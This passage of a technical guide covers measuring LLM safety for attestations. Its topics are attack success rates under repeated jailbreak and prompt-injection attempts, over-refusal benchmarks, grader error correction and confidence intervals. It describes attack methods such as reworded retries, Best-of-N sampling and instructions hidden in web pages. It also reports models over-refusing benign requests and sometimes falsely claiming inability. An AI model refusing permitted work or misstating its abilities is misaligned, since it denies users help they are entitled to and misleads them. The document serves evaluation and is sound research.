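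Unequal goals can explain the shortfall. If Model M always refuses one goal and another has a 6% chance of success per attempt, the average chance is still 3%. After ten attempts, the first goal's chance of success is still zero and the second's is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. The average is 23%, less than the 26% for two goals with a 3% chance each. Extra attempts don't help with the impossible goal, and they are often redundant for the easier one because one success is enough. Because 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ is a concave function of *p*, its average over unequal goals cannot exceed its value at the average *p*.

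The table gives the expected number of successes for four imaginary sets of 400 goals, all with independent attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for every goal | 12 | 105 | 381 |
| 100% for 12 goals, zero for 388 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 17% for 71 goals, zero for 329 | 12 | 60 | 71 |
| Varies smoothly, with most goals close to zero | 12 | 60 | 134 |

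All four sets have a 3% success rate on the first attempt, so readers can't work out the rate within ten attempts from that figure alone. The last two rows match both of Model M's rates, but their success rates after 100 attempts would differ widely. Readers can't work out the first-attempt rate from the rate within ten either. If attempts are independent, a 15% rate within ten is compatible with any first-attempt rate from 1.6%, if all goals are equally likely to succeed, to 15%, if every success comes on the first attempt.

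The last row assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate the risk at large budgets. With parameters *a* and *b*, the expected rate within *K* attempts is 1 minus the product of (*b* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*) for *j* from 0 to *K* − 1. Setting *a* = 0.12 and *b* = 3.88 reproduces Model M's 3% and 15%. But the third row fits those two results just as well, so the forecast of 134 depends on the choice of curve. A relying party worried about attackers with 100 attempts should ask for a test with that many.

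Model M's testers adapted their attack by rewording each failed request, so later attempts may have been more likely to succeed than the first, and the success rate could have exceeded 26%. It reached only 15%, probably because differences between goals lowered the rate more than any learning from failed attempts raised it.

The developer can now report any of three accurate success rates. Testers succeeded on 3% of goals at the first attempt and on 15% within ten attempts. They also succeeded on about 1.6% of all attempts, because the 340 goals they did not achieve took 3,400 attempts and the other 60 took at most a few hundred. An attestation that gives the attack success rate as 1.6%, without saying that this is the rate per attempt, would be accurate but badly misleading.

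A better report would plot how many goals had succeeded after each attempt, from the first to the tenth. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such a curve, together with a control run that repeats the unaltered requests equally often. The control shows how much of the success is due to the attack and how much to persistence. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead proposes a single score that gives less credit for a success that took more steps. This accounts for effort, which the usual rate ignores, but a low score could mean either few successes or many slow ones, and the hospital would want to know which.

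### How OpenAI and Anthropic report attacks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes fixed and adaptive tests. For the fixed test, attacker models were instructed to write prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms that would get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of these attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data, which is a sensible way to check whether Astra learned to resist only the attackers used in its training.

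As OpenAI says one should expect, the earlier models did worse on this set because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat them. The gap between Astra and its predecessors therefore probably overstates the improvement. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If those prompts had a similar origin, the same doubt applies to that comparison.

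In the adaptive test, attackers adjust their strategy over the course of a conversation. OpenAI plots the model's pass rate against the attacker's budget, and the model passes at a budget of *n* only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks. The pass rate is 100% minus the attack success rate plotted in the curve recommended above, so Model M would score 97% at a budget of one and 85% at ten. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results describe the model rather than the product.

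By contrast, the evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 "include safeguards" unless the text says otherwise. The card compares this with a "helpful-only" version that has none, so "safeguards" could mean safety training alone or separate filters as well. To avoid this ambiguity, an attestation should name each filter and say whether it was on. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A company that builds on the API can't assume it will get the claude.ai result.

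Much of the published data on repeated attempts against Anthropic's models concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on Opus 5, down from 5.5% on Opus 4.8.

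VentureBeat reported that the card for the older Opus 4.6 gave a fuller breakdown by product, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Unlike a single figure, such a breakdown lets a buyer find the attack success rate for the conditions closest to those of its own product.

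These curves also flatten, as expected if goals differ in difficulty. The Decoder reports Gray Swan's attack success rates for Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt on every goal had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

These figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because the attacks were different and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the failures were spread over the goals. OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, averaged over individual queries. The attack therefore worked on 0.21% of queries, about a tenth of the 2.0% for Opus 5. But over 15 equal and independent attempts, 0.21% per query would become 3.1%, which is higher than the Opus 5 figure.

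A VentureBeat table mistakenly compares attack success rates from different tests. It lists single-attempt rates "in coding" of 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's o1. Elsewhere in the same article, the 4.7% is given as Opus 4.5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark for agents, and the 89% is attributed to other testers who attacked GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it. VentureBeat acknowledges that such tests differ in attack surface, attempt count and success criteria, so their results should not appear in the same row.

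### Standard test suites

A shared suite removes some of these differences by fixing the goals, the attacks and the grader. HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early example. It also standardised the length of replies, because the measured success rate fell as replies grew longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the grader was at fault, since adding text to a harmful answer does not make it harmless. HarmBench's goals have been public for years, so a good score now may partly reflect familiarity with them.

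MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains a more recent suite called AILuminate, which grades chat models across a range of hazards and keeps some of its prompts secret. Its jailbreak benchmark compares a model's safety with and without attacks and reports the drop. The drop isolates the effect of the attacks, but a model that is already unsafe can show only a small drop, so a relying party also needs the score without attacks.

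Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no protocol that both covers all the main dimensions of safety and is applied consistently by developers to leading models. Organisations still choose their own attackers, attempt budgets and graders. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the attempt budgets before the test, which would stop a developer from seeing how attack success varies with the number of attempts and then publishing only the most flattering result.

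Research from 2025 and 2026 has generally found that defences which stop nearly every attack in a fixed set fail much more often once attackers adapt to them. Model M's developer could therefore use a standard suite to compare its model with others, but should base any claim about resistance to determined attackers on an adaptive test.

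## Measuring the quality of refusals

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%. To measure over-refusal alongside the larger attack test, the developer sent Model M 500 new prompts that look alarming but are acceptable, such as a nurse's question about how much of a painkiller is lethal. Model M refused 35 of them (7%), answered 25 only in part (5%) and the other 440 in full.

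The 7% doesn't show an improvement on the 9% from the earlier test, because the prompts were different. The earlier graders also had only two labels, "refused" and "answered", so some of their 45 refusals may have been partial answers.

### Four possible outcomes

The simplest summary sorts requests into acceptable and harmful, and responses into answers and refusals. For Model M's harmful requests, the table below includes only the first of the ten attempts at each goal, in which the testers sent the request as written.

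| Request | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (500) | 465 | 35 (over-refusal) |
| Harmful (400) | 12 (harmful compliance) | 388 |

In many tests, graders still answer only yes or no. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, instructs graders to judge only whether a reply was an unwarranted denial.

Replies counted in the same cell can differ greatly. The 465 answers include the 25 partial ones, and could include evasive replies that discuss medicine safety at length but never give the nurse a dose. Some of the 388 "refusals" may be safe, high-level help, such as a general explanation of phishing for someone who asked for a phishing email. Others may begin with an apology and then give harmful detail. Graders can easily miss an answer in a hedged reply. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which concerns cultural questions, three people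 checked 500 replies that an automatic grader had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 136 of them (27%).

A model can also refuse for the wrong reason. When a user asked how to kill a Python process (a running program), Llama 2 declined to harm "any living being, including a Python process". A model that reacts to single words in this way may refuse a malware request because it contains "virus", then comply when the attacker leaves the word out. Other models refuse a task by responding that they can't do it when they can, which misleads the user about their abilities.

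Finally, a model may treat some people or topics worse than others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models. On ToxiGen, a large set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of acceptable prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata, an Indian model, gave harmful replies to 4.2% of toxic prompts overall and to 9.0% of those about mental disability. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for the mix of prompts, because a group that appears more often in toxic prompts will attract more refusals even from a model with no bias against it.

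The tests were only in English. To compare languages or dialects, a developer could rewrite the same prompts in each, ask fluent speakers to confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and compare refusals prompt by prompt.

### How testers build alarming but acceptable prompts

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 of each of ten types, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some pair a violent verb with a harmless target, such as weeds, and some concern crimes in video games. They also wrote 200 contrasting unsafe prompts by making the smallest edit that would turn a safe prompt into a harmful one, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process.

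Without the contrasts, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. A Mistral model came close, fully refusing only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues also counted partial refusals separately. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. In some partial refusals, it objected to the idea of killing time at an airport and then suggested ways to do it.

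By 2024 the XSTest prompts had become too easy for the best models, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote about 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound dangerous but be safe. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, 600 toxic ones, and a hard set of about 1,000 that passed as safe but that at least three leading models refused.

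The weak point is the three-model vote on which prompts are safe. Cui and colleagues checked the vote against expert labels and found that it had passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. They estimate that only about 1.8% of the prompts that pass are harmful, because few of the original prompts were. But that is still about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard set. The hard set contains prompts that several models refused, and models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones, so the mislabelled prompts would tend to end up there.

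Later checks support this suspicion. *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 volunteers to judge a sample of the hard set, who classified about half of it as harmful by majority vote. The error rates in *DDOR* (2026) imply that its annotators judged 56 of 150 hard prompts (37%) to be harmful. A model that refuses a third of the hard set may therefore be making few mistakes.

Another approach is to change how a request is presented without changing the request itself. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the act, its object and its goal constant while varying the amount of detail and how alarming the wording is. Any change in the refusal rate must therefore come from the presentation.

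### When annotators disagree about the policy

It seems much easier to tell whether a model refused than whether it should have. When Zhang and colleagues' volunteers judged a request for help making a convincing replica of a university degree "for a prop or display", half considered it harmless and half suspected diploma fraud. They were similarly divided on about a third of the OR-Bench prompts they judged. By contrast, Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed on at least 93.8% of each model's replies when they only had to say whether the model had refused.

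Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

- An annotator may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the model's reply when asked to judge the request. Better training and quality checks can fix this.
- The policy may be ambiguous. If it doesn't mention replica diplomas, somebody has to rewrite it.
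- Annotators may understand the policy but hold different values. The developer then has to decide, preferably in public, how to take their views into account.

The last two can be hard to separate because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Majority voting, the usual practice, gives every prompt a label, but it hides which of these problems caused the disagreement and can overrule a minority with a good reason to object.

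Suppose Model M's developer had drafted 560 prompts and asked five annotators to apply its written policy. At least four annotators called 500 of the prompts acceptable, and only three called the other 60 acceptable. If Model M refused 35 of the 500 clear prompts and 30 of the 60 disputed ones, its over-refusal rate would be 7% on the clear prompts alone, but 11.6% (65 out of 560) if the developer counted every prompt that a majority called acceptable. The developer should therefore report the disputed prompts separately. It should also name the version of the policy, because the policy determines which prompts count as acceptable.

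### Newer tests and current scores

Recent tests often search for prompts that cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues' software repeatedly alters prompts and keeps those that models refuse but that a grader trained on the volunteers' answers classifies as safe. Ten models refused an average of 63.6% of these 1,855 prompts. This method is good for finding faults, but the refusal rate greatly overstates how often models would refuse ordinary users, because the software selected prompts that models had refused. *OVERT* (2025) extends over-refusal testing to image generators.

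*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed recent comparisons of leading chat models. The researchers, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models in May 2026 using 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set keeps the same task but changes the target from an ordinary human protein (benign) to one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use).

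Refusal rates on the benign prompts ranged from zero for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them, more than twice as many as Opus 4.5. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that a filter may be responsible. Their figures therefore describe the whole system through which customers access the model, not just its weights.

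Newer models have since replaced many of these. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of skill with laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 (7.1%). This doesn't show that Anthropic fixed its over-refusal within months, because the earlier test used different requests. Even a single model's rate depends heavily on the prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of prompts from BOLD, a set drawn from Wikipedia, compared with 11.1% from OR-Bench and 17.1% from ToxiGen. An over-refusal rate therefore means little unless the attestation names the prompt set.

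### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI published *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), which describes a way of training models that doesn't depend on a choice between answering and refusing. According to the paper, earlier models learned to judge the user's intent, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5, trained with the new method, responded to the neutral question by withholding the requested figures, referring the user to safety standards and offering to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

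The first stage of training teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a high level, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, grading models score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*), and the model receives the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A dangerous reply with *s* = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with good alternatives might have *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows.

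OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many other ways, OpenAI also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored over a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's on a four-point scale.

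The remaining failures also tended to be milder. In a test on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and its helpfulness scale gives credit for offering alternatives, which the training also rewards. OpenAI also averaged helpfulness only over safe replies, so two models' averages can cover different prompts. The human comparison is therefore better evidence that the replies are useful. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy preferred the safe-completion version of the smaller model for helpfulness 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30% of the time. However, they saw only prompts about illicit behaviour.

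Safe completions make refusal rates hard to interpret. If someone asks for a phishing email and the model explains how to recognise one, a grader who looks only for refusals will count the reply as compliance, and the model will look less safe. On acceptable requests, a safe completion can instead be counted as a refusal, because XSTest treats a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. A developer could also cut its over-refusal rate to zero by replacing every refusal with a vague answer.

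The usefulness of refusals can change while the refusal rate stays the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that aims to preserve the model's decision about when to refuse while adding explanations and constructive alternatives. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies equate refusal with safety, an assumption researchers increasingly question.

### A small set of measures

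Model M's developer could report six numbers. The first three are shares of requests, and the last three are average scores from graders. The safety scores use the scale OpenAI gave its human reviewers, which runs from unsafe (0) to safe (3). The usefulness scores use OpenAI's 1–4 scale, on which 1 means no value, 2 means general safety advice, 3 means partial help or concrete alternatives, and 4 means a full answer.

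| Measure | Formula | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate | Acceptable requests refused ÷ all acceptable requests | 35 ÷ 500 = 7% |
| Share of partial answers | Acceptable requests answered in part ÷ all acceptable requests | 25 ÷ 500 = 5% |
| Harmful-compliance rate | Direct harmful requests that got a harmful reply ÷ all direct harmful requests | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% |
| Safety score | Sum of safety marks ÷ replies to harmful requests | 1,131 ÷ 400 = 2.83 |
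| Usefulness score, acceptable requests | Sum of usefulness marks ÷ safe replies | 1,885 ÷ 500 = 3.77 |
| Usefulness score, harmful requests | Sum of usefulness marks ÷ safe replies | 566 ÷ 388 = 1.46 |

The share of partial answers should not be added to the over-refusal rate without comment. Model M did not fully answer 12% of acceptable requests, but a partial answer may be the best reply to a request that the policy only partly allows. Partial answers are also common. In RefusalBench, half of the 18 frontier models gave hedged, partial help on a notable share of the dual-use prompts, which a refusal rate alone would not show.

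The harmful-compliance rate of 3% is much lower than the 15% attack success rate because it covers only undisguised requests sent once. It shows what a careless or impulsive user could get. The safety score adds information about severity, but an average can hide a few very bad replies, so the developer should also publish how many replies received each mark. For Model M, 5 of the 12 harmful replies scored 0 and the other 7 scored 1.

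The two-by-two table would not have shown the low usefulness score on harmful requests. Of the 388 safe replies, 250 were bare refusals with a mark of 1, 98 gave safety advice and 40 gave general help or alternatives. The developer could raise this score considerably without making the model comply with any harmful request.

Each figure also needs a breakdown by topic. Suppose that the 500 acceptable prompts are divided equally between weapons, malware, fraud and self-harm, and that 20 of the 35 refusals concern self-harm. Model M then refuses 16% of acceptable questions about self-harm and 4% of those on the other three topics. A hospital whose staff often ask about suicide risk would see many more refusals than the 7% average suggests.

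### One combined score or separate figures

Buyers comparing several models would like a single number. The share of correct decisions is a poor choice because it depends on the mix of prompts. On Model M's 900 requests, a model that refuses everything would be right 44% of the time. If the developer added 1,600 harmful requests, the same model would be right 80% of the time.

Weidener and colleagues avoid this problem by using Youden's *J*, which is the refusal rate on requests that the model should refuse minus the refusal rate on those it should answer. For Model M, *J* = 0.97 − 0.07 = 0.90. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that refuses nothing.

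*J* can reveal a decline that would look like progress if only the refusal rate were measured. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate in RefusalBench rose from 75% to 91%, but *J* fell from 0.67 to 0.23 because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt and most of the additional refusals were for benign prompts.

The score still depends on somebody's decision about what a model should refuse. RefusalBench counts a refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts describe legitimate research. The benchmark also has 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. The last column below shows *J* recalculated with those prompts in place of the dual-use ones.

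| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | *J* with dual-use | *J* with openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
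| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth place to second. Depending on the policy, it either missed the danger in the dual-use prompts or was right to help the researchers. Fifteen prompts are too few for a reliable ranking, but they show how much the labels affect it.

*J* also gives equal weight to the two kinds of error. A model with 7% harmful compliance and 3% over-refusal would score 0.90, the same as Model M, but a company that serves teenagers would probably prefer Model M. Relying parties can apply their own weights if they have the separate figures, which cannot be recovered from *J*. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise argue against combining a model's capability, robustness and developer disclosures into a single safety score.

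Reporting one of the two rates would be enough if it predicted the other, but studies conflict on whether it does. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing a hard set of supposedly safe prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between over-refusal and harmful compliance.

The studies tested different models and measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues treated refusal itself as safety, so a model that refuses readily would score high on both safety and over-refusal, and any harmful prompts in the hard set would strengthen the correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas counted safe answers as safe, which seems better, but many of their models had almost no harmful compliance, which left little variation to explain. Their results for individual models are more convincing. Qwen-2.5-7B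 had low rates of both errors (0.8% over-refusal and 0.2% harmful compliance on OR-Bench), while Airavata had high rates of both (40.7% and 11.7%).

A trade-off curve is useful when a single system has a setting that exchanges one error for the other. Model M's input filter blocks messages that score above 0.80. If the developer repeated the test at other thresholds, it might find:

| Filter threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | *J* |
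|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12% | 1.5% | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 6.5% | 0.90 |

A customer who can choose the threshold could use this table to pick the balance that suits its users, though *J* would be little help because it barely distinguishes the last two rows. But each row describes a different system with a different manifest, and the attestation covers only the row for 0.80. A scatter plot of many different models doesn't show what would happen if one developer changed a setting, so it isn't a trade-off curve.

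The over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates must come from the same configuration, because a system prompt can change both. In XSTest, the Mistral model fully or partly refused 1.6% of safe prompts without a protective system prompt and 18.8% with one. The system prompt also made the model less likely to comply with unsafe prompts. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on a sample of 36 requests, and the refusal rates of the three models from companies other than Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points.

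Suppose that with both filters off, Model M had 2% over-refusal and 9% harmful compliance. A developer that reported the 2% over-refusal from this test and the 3% harmful compliance from the test with filters on would describe a system that no customer could use. Both rates should therefore appear beside the hash of a single manifest.

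## Working out how sure the numbers are

On the first attempt, testers got harmful replies from Model M on 12 of 400 goals (3%), and the model refused 35 of 500 acceptable prompts (7%). The hospital wants to know how Model M will treat other requests like these, and both figures could be wrong for those requests. The grader may have misjudged some replies, and a fresh set of goals would have given a somewhat different count. The developer can estimate both errors, but it is much harder to estimate the error that arises if a model recognises a test and behaves differently.

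### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The attack test produced more than 3,400 replies, too many for people to read closely, so the developer used a language model to grade them. To find out how often the grader was wrong, the developer asked people to label a sample of replies without seeing the grader's labels. Suppose they labeled 200 replies harmful and 400 harmless. If the grader flagged 180 of the 200 harmful replies, its sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it flags, is 0.90. If it passed 398 of the 400 harmless replies, its specificity, the share of harmless replies it passes, is 0.995.

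The observed rate combines the harmful replies that the grader catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For Model M, this is (0.03 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or about 2.8%. Of the 12 flagged replies, about ten were probably harmful and two were false alarms, and the grader probably missed one more harmful reply. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

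The correction is small here only because the grader's specificity is so high. Harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by about 35 to one, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are successful attacks. With a specificity of 0.97, the grader would flag 3% of the replies from a model that never gave a harmful one, so Model M's 3% would be no evidence of harm.

Repeated attempts give the grader more chances to raise a false alarm. If its errors are independent, it passes ten harmless replies in a row with probability 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%. It would therefore mark 4.9% of goals, about 20 of 400, as broken within ten attempts even if every reply were harmless.

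This makes the 15% success rate within ten attempts less certain than it looks. If the grader's errors are independent, the corrected rate is about 12%, or 47 goals instead of 60. But the grader might make the same mistake on every reply about a particular goal. Repetition would then add no false alarms, and the corrected rate would be about 16%. The developer could have people read all 60 flagged replies, which would remove the false alarms but not find the harmful replies that the grader missed. After each false alarm, the testers should also use that goal's remaining attempts.

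### How reliable graders are in practice

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety graders with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the graders did only slightly better than chance. The Best-of-N attack sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a grader scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

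These results may not apply to ordinary replies, because the researchers labelled only replies that another grader had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals that almost any grader would pass. By the paper's counts, people judged 5,205 of the 6,642 replies harmless, though its percentages give the opposite split, apparently by mistake. The graders therefore failed on replies that look harmful, but an attacker who keeps trying will produce many of these. Combining several graders did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

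Several other studies checked a single grader on their own replies, which gives figures that fit the correction formula:

- *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) concerns harmful images that attackers split into pieces.
- *SARSteer* (2025) concerns models that accept audio.
- *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) concerns agents that remember earlier tasks.
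- *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) concerns the language and time frame of requests.

The percentages below follow from their published counts.

| Replies | Number labelled | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harm the grader would report for a harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split images | 375 | 92.1% | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| Audio | 500 | 98.4% | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| Agent without memory | 855 | 95.2% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
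| Same agent with memory | 855 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| Language and time frame | 270 | about 87% | about 87% | about 13% |

None of these graders comes close to the 99.5% specificity of the invented grader in the Model M example, and all of them would report a harm rate above 3% for a model that gave no harmful replies. Their specificity may be higher in an ordinary test, where more of the replies are plain refusals. Still, a developer that claims a 3% rate based on an unchecked grader is claiming more precision than most graders have.

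Overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for separate figures on false alarms and misses. The graders for split images and audio agreed with people about equally often (91.7% and 90.8%). But the split-image grader made 12 false alarms and 19 misses, which nearly cancel out, while the audio grader made 43 false alarms and only 3 misses.

Published error rates can also have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is the 26 harmful replies that the grader missed, divided by all 270 replies. The formula uses the share of harmful replies that the grader missed, which the paper's other figures imply was about 13%.

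The two rows for the agent come from the same grader, whose specificity fell by 12 points when the agent used its memory. A grader's error rates therefore depend on what it is grading, which can make models look different when they aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time, and a grader that correctly judges 80% of the replies from each. The grader misses more harmful replies from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless replies from the second, so the measured success rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

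The correction can make such a comparison worse. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's *J* for the grader, and a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined the effect of measuring a grader's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. On biology exam questions, the same grader had a *J* of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Reusing the error rates could then rank the less accurate model first with high apparent confidence.

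Model M's developer can't avoid this problem completely. Model M gave too few harmful replies to fill a sample of 200, so most of the sample had to come from an older, weaker model. The 400 harmless replies came from Model M itself. Their source matters more because they are used to measure specificity, which affects the result far more than sensitivity does.

### Sampling error and pass marks

Even a perfect grader would leave the luck of which goals the developer happened to write. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

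|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of goals or prompts. In other words, it leaves out the true rates that would make the observed result a surprise. For 12 of 400 goals the interval is 1.7% to 5.2%, and for 35 of 500 prompts it is 5.1% to 9.6%. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh goals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

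Suppose the hospital sets pass marks of 5% for harmful compliance and 10% for over-refusal, and requires the upper end of each interval to be below the mark. Model M fails on harmful compliance, where the upper end is 5.2%, and passes on over-refusal, where it is 9.6%. The harmful compliance test was too small to rule out a true rate above 5%, but it didn't show that the true rate is that high. Model M would have passed with 11 successes among the 400 goals, or with the same 3% rate among 600.

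If the hospital compared the pass mark with the observed rate instead of the upper bound, it would reward small tests. A developer that tried 50 goals and saw no failures would report 0%. But a model with a true harm rate of 5.8% would also have no failures in 50 goals 5% of the time, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound is therefore 5.8%, which is above the 5% pass mark, so the model fails despite its perfect score.

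This last bound is one-sided, so it allows a 5% chance of setting the limit too low. The Wilson intervals above allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With a one-sided 95% bound, Model M's upper limit for harmful compliance would be 4.7%, and the model would pass. The developer and the hospital should therefore agree on the rule before the test, and the attestation should state it.

None of these intervals includes the uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which are also estimated from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues give a formula that adds it. For Model M's true rate, the formula gives an interval of 0.8% to 5.2%. About 82% of the variance comes from the 400 goals, 17% from the estimate of specificity and less than 1% from the estimate of sensitivity. If the developer can label more replies, it should mostly label harmless ones, because those improve the estimate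 of specificity.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the pass mark and leave the observed rate as it is. With Model M's grader, a true rate of 5% would be measured on average as 0.90 × 5% + 0.005 × 95%, or just under 5%. They then subtract a margin for chance in both the test and the labelled sample. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the highest passing rate is 3.1%, and Model M narrowly passes. At a 2.5% risk, the highest passing rate is 2.7%, and Model M fails. The cut-off relies on a normal approximation, which is rough with only 12 successes, so a margin of a tenth of a point is too small to base a purchase on.

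### When prompts resemble each other

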